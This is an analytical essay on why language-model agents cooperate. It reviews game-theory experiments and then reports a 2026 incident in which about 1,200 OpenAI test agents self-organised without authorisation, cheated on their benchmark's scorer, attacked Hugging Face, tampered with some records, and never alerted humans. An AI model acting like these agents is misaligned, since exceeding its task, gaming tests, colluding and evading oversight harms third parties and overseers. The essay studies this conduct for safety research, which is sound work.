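Language-model agents may cooperate for at least three reasons. Cooperation may serve each agent's own interests, as it does under a good contract. The agents may be copies of one model, so they make the same choice or expect each other to. Or training may have made them agreeable, so they go along with whoever they are talking to. These explanations predict different results when we change the experiment.

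| Change | If interests agree | If similarity matters | If training made them agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Make defection pay better for each agent** | Cooperation falls | Copies can keep cooperating | Cooperation continues |
| **Replace a copy with an equally able, different model** | Little change | Cooperation falls | Little change if the new model is also agreeable |
| **Have a partner ask for something that hurts both** | The agent refuses | The agent refuses | The agent tends to agree |

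Tewolde and colleagues' results mostly support the explanation from interests. The newer models defected when defecting earned them more points, cooperated much more when contracts or mediators removed that advantage, and gave their own payoffs as the reason. Without contracts or mediators, hardly any of them mentioned trust or the good of the group. But the instructions told the models to maximise their own points, so the experiment shows that they can act selfishly when told to, not how they would behave without that instruction.

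The same experiment counts against the idea that similarity is enough for cooperation, because the newer models also defected against their own copies. We would expect copies to make the same choice, but that choice can be to defect. A copy can only reason about its similarity to its partner if it knows about it, so a better test would truthfully tell some agents that they faced a copy, tell others that they faced a different model, and keep the payoffs the same. Similarity can also make coordination harder, since Riedl's agents needed to make different guesses.

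Many experiments can't isolate the effect of similarity between agents. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, every team in the fishing game consists of copies of one model. This prevents differences in ability from affecting the results, but it leaves no mixed teams for comparison. Mixed teams of equally able models would help, although models equally able at a particular game may take some work to find.

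Agreeableness is harder to isolate. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of Tewolde and colleagues' one-off games, which could reflect either agreeableness or a random choice between two moves. It sometimes did act at random, even after working out which move was best. We could tell these explanations apart by changing how friendly the partner is while keeping the payoffs constant, because only an agreeable agent should respond to the change.

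*Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a version of GovSim in which agents see one another's past catches but can't discuss them. It also omits the original's hint about what would happen if everyone did what the agent was about to do. If agents still preserve the fishery, it can't be merely because someone persuaded them or gave them the argument. They might still have learned a general habit of restraint in training. It would help to include a setting in which taking more now does no lasting damage, because an agent that understands the situation should then take more.

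Why agents cooperate also matters when people want to stop them from doing so. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents playing rival firms that choose how much to produce tended to cooperate when they had the opportunity, though the results depended on the prompt and the model. Firms that cooperate in this way restrict their output, which raises prices and hurts their customers. If the agents cooperate because they are copies of the same model, a regulator could require competing firms to use different models. If they cooperate because it is profitable, different models would probably learn to do the same, and the regulator would have to change what the firms gain from cooperating.

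## What was observed when AI agents organised themselves in July 2026

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the number of agents, their goals and what each could see. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks formed a large group that nobody had planned, cheated on the test together and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents divided up work, made rules and persuaded one another to make sacrifices.

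### How the group formed

From July 7 onwards, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found one another between July 8 and July 13 and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The group began when an agent that was stuck on its task asked others for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 700 eventually took part in the attack. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

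These agents had much less to fight over than the agents that shared a fishery, because they could all use the same way of passing the test, whereas only one agent can take a given fish. Sharing a way of passing also took only a message. Many of the agents were also stuck. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed were among those 198.

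A selfish agent might still leave the research to others. Suppose one of 100 agents spends a day on research. This raises every agent's chance of passing, including its own, by half a percentage point, but losing time for its own task lowers its chance by 2 points. The research adds 50 points across the group but leaves the researcher 1.5 points worse off, so a selfish agent does best by contributing nothing, as in the public-goods game.

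Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding of this kind. Agents did prefer work that would help with their own tasks, and a small fraction worked on little else, but most joined whatever project was under way. This is less surprising if their tasks were impossible. An agent that can't pass honestly loses nothing by spending a day on research, so in the example it would gain half a point instead of losing 1.5. The lack of free-riding may therefore mainly reflect how many agents had no honest way to pass.

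Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack started quickly joined it, though some may have taken part only briefly. This share is higher than 700 out of 1,200 because many of the 1,200 weren't running at the time. We can't infer much from either figure about the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, most of which never joined the group.

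About 20% of the agents were taking part until one announced a breakthrough, and then the share rose rapidly. This rise doesn't by itself show that the group had a goal, because copies of one model with similar problems could be expected to react alike to the same news, just as people scattered around a park all run for shelter when it rains. But unlike people running for shelter, the agents also specialised. They split the attack into what they called lanes, and some took on the job of assigning others to them.

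### Coordinators

The most active coordinator during the first days arrived about ten hours after the group formed. It had the same task as the agent that started the group but a much larger budget, which let it run longer, so the founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its work. The newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active, with its share falling from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it. Because the sample was small, the share among all agents could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

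The main coordinator had a lot of influence for one agent among 1,200, but about nine in ten assignments came from others. It also had little to do with starting the group's largest project, the attack on Hugging Face. The founder prompted the search for a way in, other agents found one, and still others coordinated the attack. The main coordinator sent some assignments once the attack was under way and seemed to lose interest when they turned up nothing useful. Hundreds of agents dropped their other work for a project that the coordinator had not made a priority, which would have been unlikely if it had ruled the group.

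The agents' reasons for joining also suggest that few were simply following orders. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model could tag each agent with several reasons, and the table lists the main ones.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **To learn about the test's automated scorer or gain access to it** | 97 |
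| **To find solutions or records of earlier attempts** | 89 |
| **To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials** | 66 |
| **To explore and see what turned up** | 44 |
| **Because of an assignment or a division of labour** | 25 |
| **To help peers or strengthen the group** | 21 |

Nearly all of them expected the attack to produce something they could use themselves. The researchers had no time to check the tags in detail, so small differences between rows mean little, but the gap between 97 and 25 is large.

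Some agents did defer to others. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't authorise this. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission and ran the code. So one agent could decide what another did, as in domination. But almost any agent could give such an order, which is closer to the random dictator in the simulated countries than to a permanent one. Those countries became unpredictable because their citizens wanted different things, but these agents had much the same goal, so it mattered less which of them gave the orders.

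### Holds, vetoes and promises

Agents working on the same files and systems can easily undo one another's work. Within days, the group developed rules to prevent this. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait, STOP to end an activity, or VETO to block a proposal. A shared item could have an owner, and only the owner was supposed to change it.

In one case these rules worked much as they would in a well-run office. An agent that Wijk and colleagues call B owned a file that its team needed. The file disappeared and B didn't respond. B's teammate D had a copy but wasn't sure whether breaking the ownership rule was worse than leaving the file missing. D looked up how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown so that others could object, and restored the file when nobody did. When B returned, it thanked D for stepping in and said it would hold off on making changes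 itself.

One agent announced a risky plan and invited vetoes, but waited only about 40 seconds before going ahead. Another found that someone had changed its files despite its HOLD, and resolved to change them back and post a veto. A third noticed that many agents were violating a hold and decided to keep to it anyway. Its decision differed from the kind of strategy that supports cooperation in game theory, where each party complies only as long as the others do.

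A commitment is of little use if nobody knows who made it. On July 13 an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically so that others could check who had written them. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published the keys needed for checking and sent 429 signed messages. At least one recipient acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A signature proves only who gave an order or made a promise. It doesn't make anyone keep the promise or follow the order, whereas the contracts in *CoopEval* penalised defectors.

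Following a hold usually delays an agent only briefly, but keeping a promise could do it much more harm. One agent had promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly ruin its chance of completing its own task, but when the time came it tried to put this off for two hours. Another agent urged it to honour the commitment. The first agent wrote in its reasoning that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that continuity and fairness were reasons to go ahead. It decided to keep its word, though Wijk and colleagues don't know whether it did.

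The agent may have made that decision because it cared about the other agents, because training had given it a habit of cooperating, or because it thought it would lose little by keeping the promise. Fear of retaliation can't easily explain the decision, and neither can the worry about later lapses that sustains personal rules, because the agent expected the experiment to end its task and so had little future to protect.

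### Exchange, refusal and dispute

If the agents had bargained, we would expect to see conditional offers and refusals that led to better terms. Explicit trades made up a very small minority of the activity that Wijk and colleagues examined, and agents mostly gave information away. In one trade, two agents each needed someone to keep a piece of work in place in case they crashed. One offered to watch over the other's work if the other did the same, and the second agent confirmed that it was doing so. Both gained, and neither had to take up the other's goal, just as when Bill and Rose swapped caps. OpenAI also says that agents offered expertise in exchange for help elsewhere.

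The agents may have traded little because they wanted the same thing. Bargaining is useful when parties want different outcomes, and an agent gains little by asking for something in return for a discovery if others are already posting theirs for free. So the scarcity of trades doesn't show that the agents had overcome their differences, since they may have had few to begin with.

Some agents refused to take part, including one that concluded the attack was malicious. OpenAI quotes others that withdrew on similar grounds, and reports that a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. No share of the results would have removed these agents' objection, so they weren't bargaining for a better deal. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but that ethical concerns rarely limited what they did. One reasoned that it should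 continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

Objections had more effect when they concerned a single tactic. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and invited the others to consent or veto. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea. It gave up little by complying, because the veto did not affect the wider project.

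A dissenter could have done far more by alerting a human. A scan of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered this but none tried it, so the group never had to deal with a member trying to expose it. Some thought alerting a human wasn't their task or saw no way to do it, and some raised their concerns with the group instead, as if it were the proper authority.

The open disputes were mostly about resources that the agents couldn't all use at once. OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that another agent's programs kept blocking its team's queue and that requests to pause them had gone unanswered. The agents were in the same position as those in the fishery, since one agent's use of the queue delayed everyone else. They could have agreed to take turns or share out the queue, but in this example they didn't.

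### What the sacrifices cost

Several projects needed agents to try experiments that could end their own run or ruin their task, and many agreed. One agent was urged to test something that might cause a permanent crash. It accepted, announced the test and was not heard from again. Ten minutes later, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived single agent probably wouldn't have, often because members took such risks.

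The sacrifices are stronger evidence that agents put the group ahead of themselves if the agents thought they were giving up a good chance of passing. Suppose an agent can give up its own chance to run an experiment that would raise the chance of passing by 1 percentage point for each of 200 other agents, which adds up to two extra passes on average. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of passing, it should volunteer only if it cares about another agent's success at least a quarter as much as its own (0.5 divided by 2). If it thinks it has a 2% chance, it needs to care only a hundredth as much.

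Most of the volunteers were probably closer to the second case. The main coordinator often appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left. Many agents also believed they had already spoiled their chances, because they had seen the answer to their task and thought the scorer would detect and penalise this. One recruiter told such an agent that taking part would not lower its score and that the result would save hundreds of others.

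The agent that invented one of these risky experiments called it off when its own turn came, minutes before submitting its work. It thought it already had a good chance of passing, and it estimated that the experiment would help it in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%. In the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote, the agent doesn't mention what the others might have learned.

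The best counterexample is an agent that volunteered even though it had a very large budget left. It worried that it would forfeit its chance, and others pressed it to make the sacrifice at once. But it too believed it had spoiled its score, and it agreed after concluding that its utility was perhaps already near zero. Wijk and colleagues found this case late and couldn't determine how it ended.

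Some agents took risks without being pressured. They arranged for information to reach the group after their own runs had ended, with no sign that anyone had asked them to. One noted that it would never see the result and called the act altruistic. These acts are better evidence of concern for others than the recruiters' successes are, though many of these agents were also near the end of their budgets.

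The sacrifices are limited evidence about conflict of interest, because they show that agents were willing to help others when they had little to lose, but show little about what agents would have done with a lot to lose. They do support treating the group as one agent when predicting its behaviour. A single agent that controlled all 1,200 members and wanted as many passes as possible would also use those with the least to lose for its dangerous experiments. The group came close to that pattern without anyone in overall control.

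The agents were wrong about the scorer, however. The version OpenAI used never checked how an agent had obtained its answer, so agents with the right answer could have passed by submitting it. Some of the volunteers therefore gave up much more than they realised, though a loss they didn't know about doesn't make them more altruistic. To predict what the agents did, an observer would have needed to know their mistaken belief about the scorer as well as their goal. An observer who knew only the goal and the real rules of the test would have expected them to submit their answers and stop.

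### Disorder and collapse

The group wasted a lot of effort. Its main coordinator complained of too many duplicated projects. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and the first mailbox never received a message. At least three agents appear to have worked out a technique before the agent whose version spread, and their versions possibly didn't catch on because they hadn't packaged them for others to use. Another agent inferred a pattern in some technical disruptions from very little evidence and told a whole team to prepare for the next one, which didn't come when predicted. Ordinary companies have all of these problems too, so the problems are better evidence of imperfect coordination than of conflicting goals.

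The clearest break came at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, when a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. An AI analysis had picked out 11 agents as the most important coordinators of the attack, and all 11 had stopped by early that morning, after which activity dropped sharply.

We can't tell whether the group needed its leaders to function, as a drone swarm with a single controller does, because it lost many ordinary members at the same time. That loss would have reduced the number of messages even if the leaders had made no difference. The attack had also turned up little that helped with the scorer, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue, and Hugging Face shut them out the next day. To isolate the leaders' effect, we would have to stop 11 coordinators in one group and 11 ordinary members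 in a similar one, and compare what the remaining agents did.

Later events suggest that other agents could replace the coordinators. On July 13 a new agent was directing work, and it helped introduce the signed messages. By then the group had returned to OpenAI's own systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company detected suspicious activity there on July 19, when agents running on a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind. A later wave of agents also began signing messages, so the group's methods outlasted the agents that had developed them.

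There had also been an earlier group. OpenAI traces its first message to May 12, when an agent in training asked whether others had a file it needed. By late June, agents were sharing information regularly. OpenAI erased their messages in early July without realising how important they were, and new agents began communicating within a day of the tests restarting. The new agents had none of the old messages to build on, but OpenAI says the model behind them was trained while earlier agents were communicating, partly to improve persistence and collaboration between agents.

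The tendency to form a group thus seems to have come from the model as much as from the situation. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work together on the same task. The cause is hard to narrow down further because all three of the usual explanations for cooperation between models (shared interests, similarity and trained agreeableness) apply. Most of the agents were stuck on similar problems, nearly all were copies, and the main model had practised collaborating.

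### Two accounts and their limits

OpenAI's account of the group is broadly similar to that of Wijk and colleagues. It describes an "ecosystem" in which agents divided labour and began to pursue whatever might be useful to the collective, but adds that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence", citing agents that got in one another's way. OpenAI puts more emphasis than Wijk and colleagues on how agents adopted goals from one another without asking who had set them. This matters for predicting what a group will do, because a group whose members adopt one another's goals could end up pursuing something that none of them started with.

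The accounts emphasise different motives for the group. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer. OpenAI also acknowledges that many agents carried on because of the scorer, days after they had the right answers. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compares them to students who steal an answer key and then go looking for the surveillance footage. If the group had only wanted the answers, it should have stopped much sooner, so its interest in the scorer explains more of what it did.

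The agreement between the two accounts is weaker evidence because they are not independent. OpenAI drew on the outside investigation for its own, supplied the data and could redact the outside report. Wijk and colleagues took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, and they note where redactions occurred. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at July 7 to July 13, so OpenAI is the only source for the group's beginnings in May and its later activity.

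The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model overlooked a large amount of data, reported nonexistent differences between datasets, and made other errors that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. Copies of it had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but couldn't rule this out.

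Their most important warning about unity is that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and may have made the agents seem better coordinated than they were. They ran one scan for large joint projects and another for team structures, but had little time to read the results of either. Their account of the group therefore relies heavily on striking episodes that an AI picked out, which may not be typical.

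Missing data is a smaller problem. The researchers could trace 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in their transcripts, and they estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main channel. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, and in about 7% of the transcripts an agent had tampered with the record. All the tampering they found consisted of small, obvious tests.

These records can't replace an experiment. The causal test of Jørgensen and colleagues requires observing how a group responds when its members' goals or circumstances change, and these agents' goals stayed much the same throughout. Researchers can't simply rerun the group, because OpenAI has deactivated the main model and restricted access to it. They could still launch similar agents in a secure setting, give half of them a reward that conflicts with the other half's, and see whether the agents keep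 sharing what they find.

Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents also improvised message boards, so the behaviour isn't limited to one model. The most informative cases would be those where agents had more to lose by helping one another, such as when competing for a limited number of passes.
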